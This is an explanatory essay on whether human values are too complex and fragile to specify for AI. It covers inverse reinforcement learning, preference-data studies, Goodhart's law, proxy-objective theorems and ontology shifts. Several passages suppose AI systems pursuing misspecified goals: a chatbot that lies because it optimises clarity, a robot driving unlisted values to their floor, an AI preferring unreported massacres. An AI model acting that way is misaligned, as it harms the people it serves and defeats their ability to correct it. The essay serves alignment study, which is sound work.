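Chatbots usually understand what people mean by a request, and some critics have taken this as evidence against Yudkowsky's argument about the complexity of human values. He replied in a May 2024 note on his older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that he had never said a very capable AI would be unable to understand or predict human values. His claim is about the complexity of what someone would have to get the AI to want.

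An AI can know what people value without sharing those values, just as a con man may know better than anyone what a lonely widower longs for and use that knowledge to rob him. The AI's model of humans would cover both men's wishes and the rules of chess, but nothing in the model makes any of these the AI's own goal.

The distinction is sound, but it weakens the argument from length. When a programmer had to write everything out, the amount of data made the job hopeless. If the AI picks up most of that data while learning to predict people, the remaining job is to make its goal refer to the right part of what it knows. That may be just as hard, but the difficulty no longer comes from how much the programmer has to write.

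### Many readings of the same behaviour

One way to make an AI's goal refer to people's values is to have the AI infer those values from what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) argues that behaviour alone can't reveal what people value, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

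They assume that the AI already knows a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to predict. They then divide the policy into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a score between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if

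p(R) = her policy

Any reward function can explain a person's behavior if it is paired with the right planner, the process that turns her goals into actions. Suppose Maria eats cake every afternoon. She may like cake and act sensibly on that. She may want to lose weight but have little self-control. Or she may hate cake and be so bad at getting what she wants that she always does the opposite. Watching her for another year won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict that she will keep eating cake.

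An AI that chooses the wrong explanation could do a lot of damage. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. The AI can't rule out that function, because every reward function fits.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and find that the simplest readings of a person include some that nobody would accept, which they call degenerate. The first three readings in this table are degenerate, and the fourth reverses a reasonable one.

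| Supposed want | Supposed way of planning | What an AI would do to serve that want |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since every action scores zero | Acting in the same way whatever the want | Have no reason to do one thing rather than another |
| To do exactly what the person already does | Always taking the action with the highest immediate score | Keep the behaviour going, mistakes included |
| To avoid doing what the person already does | Always taking the action with the lowest immediate score | Try to stop the behaviour, good choices included |
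| The opposite of what the person really wants | The person's real way of planning, in reverse | Bring about what the person most wants to avoid |

The degenerate readings are short because a program can build each of them from the policy with a few extra lines. No other reading that fits the policy can be much shorter, because a program that contains it can produce the policy by applying its planner to its reward function. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for Maria's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and that each of these steps adds at most 100 bits. Then the degenerate readings take at most 1,000,100 bits each and any reading that fits takes at least 999,900, so the right reading could be at most 200 bits shorter than the degenerate ones.

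This assumes a programming language in which those extra lines are short. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the right reading is written as the single character "0" and every other reading is extremely long. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude such a language.

The fourth reading in the table uses a reversed planner, −p, which responds to any reward function as the original planner would respond to its negative. The two reversals cancel out:

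(−p)(−R) = p(R) = her policy

Adding two minus signs to a program takes very few bits, so simplicity can't tell the AI whether Maria loves cake or hates it.

### Is the right reading also the simplest?

Mindermann and Armstrong go further and argue, but do not prove, that the reading most people would call reasonable is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. If so, an AI that looked for the simplest reading would reject the reasonable one.

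Part of the argument is that a reasonable reading of human behavior has to state exactly how irrational people are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a complete reading would have to give its size for every product and every person.

Judgements about rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A reading of Maria therefore contains information about whoever made it as well as about her behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

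Critics reply that the length of the reasonable reading matters only if a shorter program produces the same behaviour. Perhaps Maria's brain combines a set of wants with a way of planning, and the shortest program for her behaviour does the same. Each degenerate reading would then be the reasonable one plus a few extra lines, so the reasonable reading would be the simplest.

They also argue that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. A degenerate theory could have initial conditions that contain the entire history of the universe and laws that do nothing. By Mindermann and Armstrong's reasoning, this theory should be almost as short as the best one. Physicists nevertheless rely on simplicity, with great success.

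Defenders answer that a reasonable reading gives not only Maria's behaviour but also which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. They compare this to two compressed files that contain the same picture. If one file also contains a second, largely unrelated picture, it has to be bigger. Similarly, the reasonable reading has to be longer unless some short rule can derive Maria's mistakes from her behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule or shown that none exists, so the conjecture remains open.

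This exchange doesn't rule out the reversed reading, because that reading is about as long as the reasonable one whether or not the reasonable one is the simplest. Critics point out that one could put a double negative into the laws of physics too. That would do no harm, because physicists use the laws and the initial conditions together, so the two minus signs cancel. But an AI that serves Maria would drop her planner and pursue only her reward function, so the minus sign in the reward function would remain.

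Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an AI needs some "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, which it can't get from observation alone. They hope a few simple ones will do. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

A few bits would be enough to exclude the four readings in the table, but other readings nearly as bad would replace them. One example is that Maria has normal wants at weekends but on weekdays wants only to do exactly what she does.

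Language models might supply better assumptions. The text they learn from is full of remarks like "she ate the cake although she was trying to lose weight", which distinguish what someone wants from a lapse. A programmer could give an AI a short instruction to treat such remarks as evidence of what people want. But writing is behaviour too, and predicting it perfectly wouldn't show that people are right about each other. Somebody has to decide whether to trust the remarks, and whose to trust when people disagree. The instruction that identifies human values may well be short, but an AI can't find it by looking for the simplest account of what people do.

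### Thirty-two features

Experiments with language models give some idea of how short a description of people's values can be when the system reading it already knows a lot about people. Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, which they collect by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven collections of these choices, leaving out prompts with an objectively correct answer.

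They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other to capture how the two answers differed. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that expresses each difference as a few active features from a fixed set. They allowed 32 features for each collection, and about four were active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for the answer's length.

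They scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model, a much larger network trained to predict the same choices, averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. Some people in one collection had explained their choices, and in 60.4% of 5,000 cases the explanation matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for the same number of inactive features picked at random.

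A list of thirty-two phrases is short, but it doesn't specify human values. Some of the most influential features concern formatting, such as headings and bullet points. A feature's effect can also reverse from one collection to another. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, but counted against it in HH-RLHF, a collection made for training chatbots to be helpful and harmless.

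A feature's weight can be misleading even within a single collection. In the Community Alignment collection, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. An AI that treated this weight as a value would steer people away from protecting the environment.

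*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) criticizes such methods more generally. They learn the features separately from the preferences, so a feature may not matter to anyone's choice. They also usually give each feature the same weight for every question, whereas a person would care about sustainability when planning a power station but not when asking for a joke.

Preference data have the same blind spot as survey data. If both answers in every pair respect the reader's freedom, the choices don't show how much people value freedom. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express.

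### A person in a few sentences

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested how well a short text can stand in for an individual. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a description of the values that might explain them. A second model used only that description to predict the person's other ratings. For comparison, the researchers also trained the second model with the original ratings in place of the description, and with no information about the person at all. The share of useful information that the description keeps is

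(error with nothing − error with description) / (error with nothing − error with ratings)

If, for illustration, these errors are 1.00 with nothing, 0.85 with the description and 0.80 with the ratings, the description keeps 0.15/0.20, or 75%.

The best descriptions kept more than 70% in all four of the larger datasets, which covered political opinions in the United States, hate speech, toxic language in chatbot conversations, and moral judgements. In the moral dataset, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as if it were a separate rater, so that result is only weak evidence of how briefly one can describe a real person.

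The descriptions seem to work through the ordinary meaning of their words. For the choice not to get a vaccine, the second model gave a 92% chance that someone with a "strong belief in individual liberty and autonomy" would call it moral, and a 94% chance that someone who puts the collective good first would call it immoral. Given two descriptions and two sets of predictions, another language model matched them correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset.

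Sorensen and colleagues then sorted the raters into groups and gave each group a single description. Two groups were enough to keep 60% of the useful information about toxicity ratings and 51% of that about political opinions, and eight groups did about as well as individual descriptions. The two political groups were mostly liberals and conservatives, and the two toxicity groups differed mainly in how much offensive language they would tolerate. Grouping worked much less well for hate speech and moral judgements. The researchers couldn't tell whether raters' differences on those topics are more varied or their method had failed to find the best groups.

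These results resemble Schwartz's and have the same limit. Even the model given no information about the individual had learned from other people's ratings, so the description only had to add what was particular to that person.

The experiment also relied on the model's prior knowledge. A hundred-word description takes up less than a kilobyte, but the model that interpreted it has nine billion parameters, which fill about 18 gigabytes at two bytes each. Much of that has nothing to do with values, but the model needs some of it to interpret a phrase like "individual liberty". The experiment is good evidence that the conditional complexity of one person's opinions on a given subject can be low, but it doesn't show how long a description of those opinions would have to be without that prior knowledge.

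A description that predicts well can still be false. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several different sets of values may explain the same ratings, and that the first model may choose between them arbitrarily. The example of Maria's cake shows the same problem on a larger scale.

### Three thousand names for values

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) found many more values in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, with 3,307 distinct values in Claude's answers and 2,483 among users. The study started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on fact. Claude then named the values that its own answers expressed and those that users explicitly stated.

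The researchers grouped the 3,307 values into 266 clusters, then 26, and finally five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal values. All of Schwartz's basic values seemed to have an equivalent in this hierarchy. The number of values depends on the level at which they are counted, as it does in the trees of human goals and motives.

The total counts labels, so it is weaker support than it seems for Yudkowsky's view that values are many. "Clarity", "clear communication" and "directness", for example, are separate entries. Users stated "authenticity" most often, mainly when they wanted help with marketing, fiction or job applications, where it may describe a style of writing more than an ideal. On the other hand, the count is lower than it could have been because the researchers, to protect users' privacy, discarded anything that appeared in only one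 or a few conversations, and because more than half of the conversations contained no explicitly stated human value.

Autonomy appears in the study as "patient autonomy" in health care, "learner autonomy" in education and "team autonomy" at work. Anyone familiar with these settings can work out roughly what each involves, such as a patient's right to refuse an operation. A system without that knowledge would need a separate explanation for each setting.

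The 3,307 values in Claude's answers were also very unevenly distributed. Five of them, led by helpfulness and professionalism, made up nearly 24% of occurrences, while three-quarters each turned up less than 0.04% of the time. A short list can therefore describe a typical conversation well but omit values such as "filial piety", which matter a great deal in the few conversations where they arise.

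### Good predictions and good goals

A short description of human values can leave out a value that rarely matters and still predict ordinary judgements well. For example, suppose a rule always prefers the clearer of two answers and ignores honesty. If only three pairs in a hundred contain a lie, this omission lowers the rule's accuracy by at most three percentage points. But a chatbot that searched for the answer the rule ranks highest would lie whenever a lie was clearer than the truth. The experiments with preference data and value profiles tested predictions on cases much like those the models had learned from, so they can't show whether a compact description stays accurate when an AI optimises strongly for it.

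Movva and colleagues report that in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, answers that expressed uncertainty or avoided a direct reply were 14 percentage points less likely to be preferred. The raters may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, but a chatbot trained on their choices could instead learn never to admit doubt. Earlier research had found that training on this dataset makes models overconfident.

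The same study used a single feature to improve a reward model's judgments about safety. LMArena's visitors tended to vote against refusals, even when the request was harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of the pairs where this feature was strongest, and retrained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a standard safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities did not suffer. One short phrase was enough to find the choices that needed changing. The phrase accurately described what the visitors preferred, but the researchers had to decide for themselves that the visitors were wrong.

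## Does losing one value ruin the outcome?

A chatbot that lies because its goal includes clarity but not honesty has lost only one value. Yudkowsky holds that such a loss can reduce the worth of the outcome by far more than that value's share. In *Value is Fragile*, he claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless human morals, and the standards people use to improve them, shape it in detail.

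Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that didn't care whether its feelings matched reality might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one loss would be this bad, not that every loss would.

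Some people reply that any intelligent mind would come to dislike repetition, because boredom is useful. Yudkowsky answers that only part of boredom is useful. A diner new to a town benefits from trying several restaurants, but once she has found the best one, she has no reason to keep exploring unless she wants variety for its own sake. Most possible agents, he argues, would explore as much as was useful and then repeat the best option forever. They wouldn't add a taste for novelty later, because they would judge that change by the values they already had.

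Not everyone agrees that these futures would be worthless. Dai saw no clear reason to keep boredom as a value, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of blissful illusion. If people's reactions to these futures are a good guide to their values, the examples show that some people's values are fragile to these losses.

### Fragile to which changes?

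Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, doubts that every small error in a description of human values would ruin the future. As Carlsmith reports, she points out that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" values are quite specific, because each removes a whole value. An AI that had every human value but cared 5% too much about adventure would also be slightly wrong, and the examples are no reason to think the future it created would be empty.

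Alex Turner, an AI researcher, thinks much of this debate is confused because fragility is a kind of sensitivity, and its size is undefined until someone specifies what changes, where the world starts and what happens next. Two people who agree completely about what is valuable may give opposite answers to "Is value fragile?" if one expects a single AI to take over quickly and maximise its goal, while the other expects many weaker AIs that people keep correcting.

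Turner also mentions a mathematical limit on the damage that some errors can do. Suppose an agent's score for a future never differs from the future's true worth by more than ε. Let A be the best future and B the one the agent chooses. The agent gives B at least as high a score as A, so

worth of B ≥ score of B − ε ≥ score of A − ε ≥ worth of A − 2ε

If futures are worth between 0 and 100 points and the agent's score for each is never wrong by more than one point, the future it chooses will be at most two points worse than the best available, however powerful the agent is. Human values are therefore not fragile to errors that are small in every possible future. Forgetting boredom removes only a few lines from the specification, but it could raise the score of the endlessly repeated experience from almost nothing to the maximum.

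For an agent that acts over time, the limit is 2ε per step, which can still be a lot. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that mistakenly adding even a small reward for something that is only useful for reaching the real goal can make an agent stop short of that goal. In an invented example, completing a project is worth 1,000 points, but the agent must then wait 10,000 steps before starting another, so even a perfect agent averages only about 0.1 points per step. If the programmer mistakenly adds one point for every step on which the agent holds the money for a project, the agent does better to keep the money forever. One point is small compared with the 1,000 for a project, but it is about ten times what the agent can average per step by completing projects.

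John Wentworth, another AI researcher, prefers to frame the question in terms of distance. Two descriptions of a good future may seem similar to a person but be far apart in an AI's representation of the world. He would therefore ask under which measures of distance human values are fragile. Researchers could study that once and then choose the measure that suits each scenario. If a single AI took over, its way of representing the world would probably determine which futures counted as similar. If AI-run companies dominated the economy, futures with similar profits might count as similar, however different they were to live in.

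Wentworth illustrates this with a second-order expansion, a way of approximating a curved surface near its highest point. Think of worth as height and the best possible world as the top of a hill. The ground there is level in every direction, so the loss from a short step depends on how sharply the hill curves. If a and b measure how far the world is from the best one in two respects, then

worth ≈ worth of the best world − ½(pa² + qb²)

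where p and q are the curvatures in the two directions. For illustration, let the best world be worth 100, with p = 0.02 and q = 8. A step of 5 in the first direction costs 0.25, while the same step in the second costs 100. The first might be the colour of people's houses and the second how much pain they feel. A slightly wrong goal does little harm if circumstances allow the AI to change only the colours.

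Wentworth says this model has a very long list of problems. One is that the formula is accurate only near the top of the hill, and a powerful AI with a wrong goal might move the world far from there.

### How hard must the agent optimise?

Carlsmith thinks the best formal argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. The chatbot that aimed at clarity and ended up lying is an example. A slightly wrong goal may agree with the right one in familiar situations, but a powerful agent searches far beyond them. If the two goals no longer agree at all in those unfamiliar situations, the future that scores highest on the wrong goal is, on average, no better than a random arrangement of matter.

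Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. The limit of 2ε shows that the agreement doesn't have to break down.

He also asks whether the optimisation has to be extreme. The standard example of an AI with the wrong goal, one whose only goal is to make paperclips, is a weak test of this. Its goal is not a slightly altered version of human values, and even a half-hearted pursuit of it produces little that people want. A better test would be an AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but interpreted these words slightly oddly. In ordinary work it might do just what people hoped, and nobody knows how much power it would need before its odd interpretations did serious damage. Some researchers have therefore proposed milder agents, such as one that picks at random from the best tenth of its options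 instead of always taking the top one.

Carlsmith separates fragility from the question of whether reflection brings people to the same values. Suppose two people begin with slightly different feelings about animals. They might agree after long thought, and then their initial differences wouldn't matter, even if any remaining difference would have been disastrous. Or they might never agree but still want similar futures. Small initial differences lead to very different futures only if reflection fails to remove them and hard optimisation magnifies them.

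If both of these things happen, humans have a problem with each other as well as with AI. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about many things today, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Anyone who thinks the slightest difference in values would make the outcome worthless must distrust almost everyone else, and perhaps their own future self. Carlsmith thinks many people with unlimited power would create a much better universe than one full of paperclips. This is a judgement rather than a finding, but most people who share it should doubt the strongest form of the fragility claim.

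### Adding or multiplying

The damage from a missing value also depends on the aggregation rule, the way separate values combine into one overall score. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources among k goods, and each good is worth the square root of what it receives. The square root makes each extra unit worth less than the last, so the best plan is to divide the units equally. If the goods add up, the total is

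k × √(100/k) = √(100k)

An agent that leaves out m of the goods divides everything among the others and gets √(100(k − m)). The share of the possible worth that it keeps is therefore

√((k − m)/k)

With five goods, each receives 20 units and the total is 22.4. If the agent omits one, the other four receive 25 units each and the total is 20, or 89% of the maximum. With two goods, omitting one reduces the total from 14.1 to 10, or 71%. The loss is smaller than the missing good's share of the original total because the agent divides that good's resources among the others.

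If an outcome's value is instead the product of the amounts of each good, omitting any one good makes the total value zero, whether the list has two goods or forty.

A short list does offer fewer opportunities for mistakes. Suppose each good has an independent 10% chance of being missing from the agent's goal. The average share of the possible worth that survives is then:

| Goods on the full list | If the goods add | If the goods multiply |
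|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 81% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% |
| 40 | 95% | 1.5% |

If the value of an outcome is the product of the goods in it, a long list of goods is far more dangerous than a short one, because there are more goods to lose and losing any one of them ruins the outcome. The length of the list hardly matters if the goods add instead, since a long list loses more goods but each is a smaller part of the whole. We therefore can't tell how fragile human values are just from how many there are.

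Some human values probably multiply the worth of others, while some just add to the total. Yudkowsky's examples look like multipliers, because each missing value affects what everything else is worth. Friendship and music may be worth nothing if nobody is conscious of them. But if gardening disappeared, music would be as good as before. This mixture would explain why he thinks some losses would ruin the future and others wouldn't. It would also mean that an AI could safely lose a dozen minor values and still fail because it lacked a single multiplier.

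Psychologists' taxonomies of values don't specify how those values combine to determine how good an outcome is overall. Someone may rate benevolence 6 and stimulation 3, but these ratings don't show whether she would consider a world without benevolence somewhat worse or worthless. A survey could investigate this by asking people to compare whole outcomes in which one good is entirely absent.

### When a missing value costs without limit

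Multiplication leads to total loss only if the missing good falls to zero. In the example with five goods, if one unit went to the missing good by accident and the other four shared the remaining 99, the product would still be 34% of its maximum. But a thorough optimiser would move that unit to the other four goods, and the product would fall to zero.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this in a model with a human and a robot. The human wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The human gives the robot a proxy, a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it indefinitely. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

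Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

Reaching the floor isn't always a disaster. In the budget example the floor is zero, and with addition the agent still keeps 89%. The second theorem gives the conditions for a loss without limit. Take any level of worth, however low. The robot will eventually push the world down to it, whichever incomplete proxy it has, if

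- pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level, and this is true of every level the human might name
- at least one of the missing attributes has a low enough floor.

In mathematical terms, the set of worlds that are both possible and at least that good must be compact, meaning it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. This condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could pursue some incomplete proxy forever while the world kept returning to an acceptable level.

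An invented example shows both conditions at work. Two goods, x and y, share 10 units of resources, and their combined worth is

(1 − 2⁻ˣ) + (1 − 2⁻ʸ)

With 5 units each of x and y, the total value is 1.94. A robot that takes only x into account lowers y to its minimum. If that minimum is zero, x rises to 10 and the total is still 1.00. If y can fall to −10, which might represent serious pain instead of comfort, the total is about −1,022. At −20, it is below minus a million. The extra units of x barely offset this loss because the value x contributes is already close to its maximum.

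If the worth were x + y, the robot would do no harm. Every unit taken from y would become a unit of x, so the total would stay at 10 however low y fell. The compactness condition fails here because the world can change forever without getting worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds under three conditions. First, the worth and the resource costs must each be sums over the separate attributes. Second, every extra unit of an attribute must raise its cost by at least some fixed amount. Third, the worth gained per unit of resources must never increase as an attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. Since worth is a sum in this case, adding values together doesn't guarantee safety. It protects against a missing value only when that value can't fall far below zero.

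Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's worth is the sum of its scores on these four things, and the squares of those scores can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement. The site improves at first, then gets worse.

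If no score can fall below zero, this is the same as the budget example, because each score is the square root of its share of the 100 units. The best total is 20, with a score of 5 for everything. The system ends with 7.1 for revenue, 7.1 for engagement and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1, or 71% of the best. A site that started with scores of 3, 4, 6 and 6 would drop from 19 to 14.1. The loss is unlimited only if a score such as well-being can keep falling below zero.

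The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine what happens when the robot must leave every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to make a robot protect many attributes that nobody has specified.

Another remedy is to let the human change the proxy at regular intervals. This helps if the robot lowers one attribute only when doing so raises another, because the human can name the attributes that matter most at the moment, let the robot improve them a little and then choose again. It doesn't help if the robot destroys things for no benefit, and the human's safest choice is then to switch the robot off at once.

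If the human can keep updating the proxy and the robot leaves everything else alone, a proxy with only two attributes at a time is enough to reach the best possible world. The human pairs the attribute that gives the most worth per unit of resources with the one that gives the least, and changes the pair as the world changes. This result shows that a very short goal can serve many values if somebody keeps revising it, but it requires diminishing returns and a human who always knows which attributes matter most.

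The robot must not change the world faster than people can react, and it must let them change its goal. Grace similarly says of AI in general that, if people can keep correcting the systems, much depends on whether the corrections keep pace with the systems' growing influence. Steve Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, adds that an AI that respected people's wish to stay in control would ask before doing anything irreversible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among the researchers who discuss limiting an AI's power to optimise as protection against a badly specified goal.

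### Is a great future a small target?

People could also miss most of the future's potential value even if no AI pursued the wrong goal. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that many futures that sound wonderful would fall far short of the best.

They give extinction a score of 0 and the best feasible future a score of 1. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. A future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call anything above 0.5 "mostly great" and anything above 0.9 a "eutopia".

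Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. It might still contain a serious mistake that nobody there notices. If a larger population of happy people is better, a hundred billion may be far too few. If happiness is all that matters, resources spent on art and achievement may be wasted, but if other things matter too, a civilisation of blissful machines would lack nearly everything of value. Often no option is acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

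Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such mistakes greatly reduce the value of the future because that value is a product of several factors. In their toy model, each factor is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the product of N factors averages 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, the average is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, only 7% of the 0.48 scored by a future at the 99.9th percentile.

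The result depends on multiplying the factors. If the same five factors are averaged instead, the typical future scores 0.5 and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.87, so the typical future achieves 58% of the best and counts as mostly great. The result also depends on the number of factors. When the factors are multiplied, splitting "happiness" into two independent factors halves the average score without changing anything about the world. Researchers can also choose how many basic values to count, but in this model the choice changes the conclusion.

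The essay also makes a more general argument that doesn't rely on the toy model. It divides moral views into "easygoing" ones, on which many futures come close to the best, and "fussy" ones, on which few do. A view is fussy if it holds that a future's value grows in proportion to its resources. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on such a view a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

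If value has an upper limit, a modest civilisation could get close to it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose x star systems full of good things are worth x/(1 + x), so that one is worth 0.5 and no number is worth more than 1, and bad systems have equal negative value. Now imagine a civilisation of 10²² star systems, one of which is terrible. If one scores the good and the bad separately and then adds the scores, the total is about 0.5, so a single bad system keeps the future from being mostly great. If one subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula, the total is nearly 1.

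Subtracting first makes the view easygoing, but it also means that a million galaxies of misery, with just enough good elsewhere to balance them, would score 0, and adding one happy star system would raise the score to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible and conclude that most reasonable views are fussy. Someone confident that the common-sense utopia would be nearly ideal could instead accept this odd result, since the alternatives are odd too.

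*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 exclude futures worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because the product of two negative factors is positive. Moorhouse answers in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill left such futures out to concentrate on improving good ones, not because they thought the bad ones were very unlikely.

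Even if few possible futures are good, reaching one isn't necessarily hard if people aim for it. In a discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, one reader suggests that people disagree about which future is best because humanity hasn't yet thought about it carefully enough. The essay leaves open whether more thought would lead them to agree.

Moorhouse also warns that a low score need not mean a bleak future. A world with one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still be far better than today's, with joy, freedom and discovery. This differs greatly from Yudkowsky's examples, which are futures with almost nothing worth having.

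Another reader asks whether it would be wiser to keep improving society than to aim at an ideal it will probably miss. Moorhouse hopes the two approaches mostly recommend the same actions. For example, both give people reason to prevent a small group from gaining too much power.

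## Which concepts carry over when the world model changes?

Whether a value concept carries over after an ontology shift depends on the concept and on how the agent translates its goal.

### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc works out his proposed translation for finite state models, which have a limited number of states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading.

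To translate a utility function from an old model to a new one, the agent needs to know how likely each new state is to correspond to each old one. The utility of a new state is then a weighted average:

utility of new state = Σ (probability that it corresponds to an old state × utility of that old state)

De Blanc finds these probabilities by looking for two maps, one from the new model to the old and one back, that make the models behave as similarly as possible. To predict what an action will do, the agent could translate its current state into the old model, simulate the action there and translate the result back. With good maps, the result nearly matches the new model's own prediction, and the same is true when the agent starts from the old model. The maps should also preserve predictions about sensor readings. A program adds up the mismatches and adjusts the maps until the total stops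 falling.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore scores 1 and every other position scores 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

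This case is easy partly because the sensors identify both ends. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third position instead. Under the same map, the new fourth position scores 1 and the middle one scores 0.496, so the agent would stand one step from the right end. The programmer would want that if "third" meant "one step from the right end", but not if it meant "two steps from the left end". We can't tell from the old model which the programmer meant, because both descriptions fit the same position in it.

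De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only finite state models, needs too much computation for large ontologies, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. A bad translation might also be hard to spot in a larger system. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* warns that such a change could go undetected until something went wrong.

### Agents that keep their first ontology

Critics object that some agents would never switch ontologies. If designers write an agent's goal and its initial beliefs in the same terms, the agent will try to explain everything it observes in those terms. It will either build a more and more elaborate model out of them or become increasingly confused, but its utility function stays well defined in both cases.

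That avoids the crisis de Blanc describes, but it doesn't protect what the designers wanted. Imagine a heating system that can think only in terms of caloric. It notices that drilling metal produces heat for as long as drilling continues, which is hard to explain if nobody can create caloric. It might conclude that metal contains an enormous hidden reserve of the fluid. Its goal of filling the room with caloric is still well defined, but it may now pursue it by bringing in a block of cold metal.

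In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Dai suggests that people do something similar, keeping their old ontology and values and adding a few rules for when to consult the new physics. A cook who knows that heat is moving molecules still thinks about hot pans, and needs the molecules only to understand something unusual, such as a pressure cooker. People can therefore use physics without deciding which movements of particles constitute pain, or which constitute themselves.

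An old ontology is enough as long as it covers the choices people face. Learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't stop anyone eating them, which is why one reader saw no crisis here. But somebody who has to decide whether a computer program can suffer must also work out which physical processes amount to pain.

### What do human values refer to?

An AI with a better model of the world than ours would have to translate our values into that model. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, things that people infer rather than observe directly. Our eyes receive only light, but we care about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers. Wanting strangers to be happy is also different from wanting to believe that they are. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If the person ranks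 a world lower only when the pictures show mass graves, the AI may learn to prefer massacres that nobody reports.

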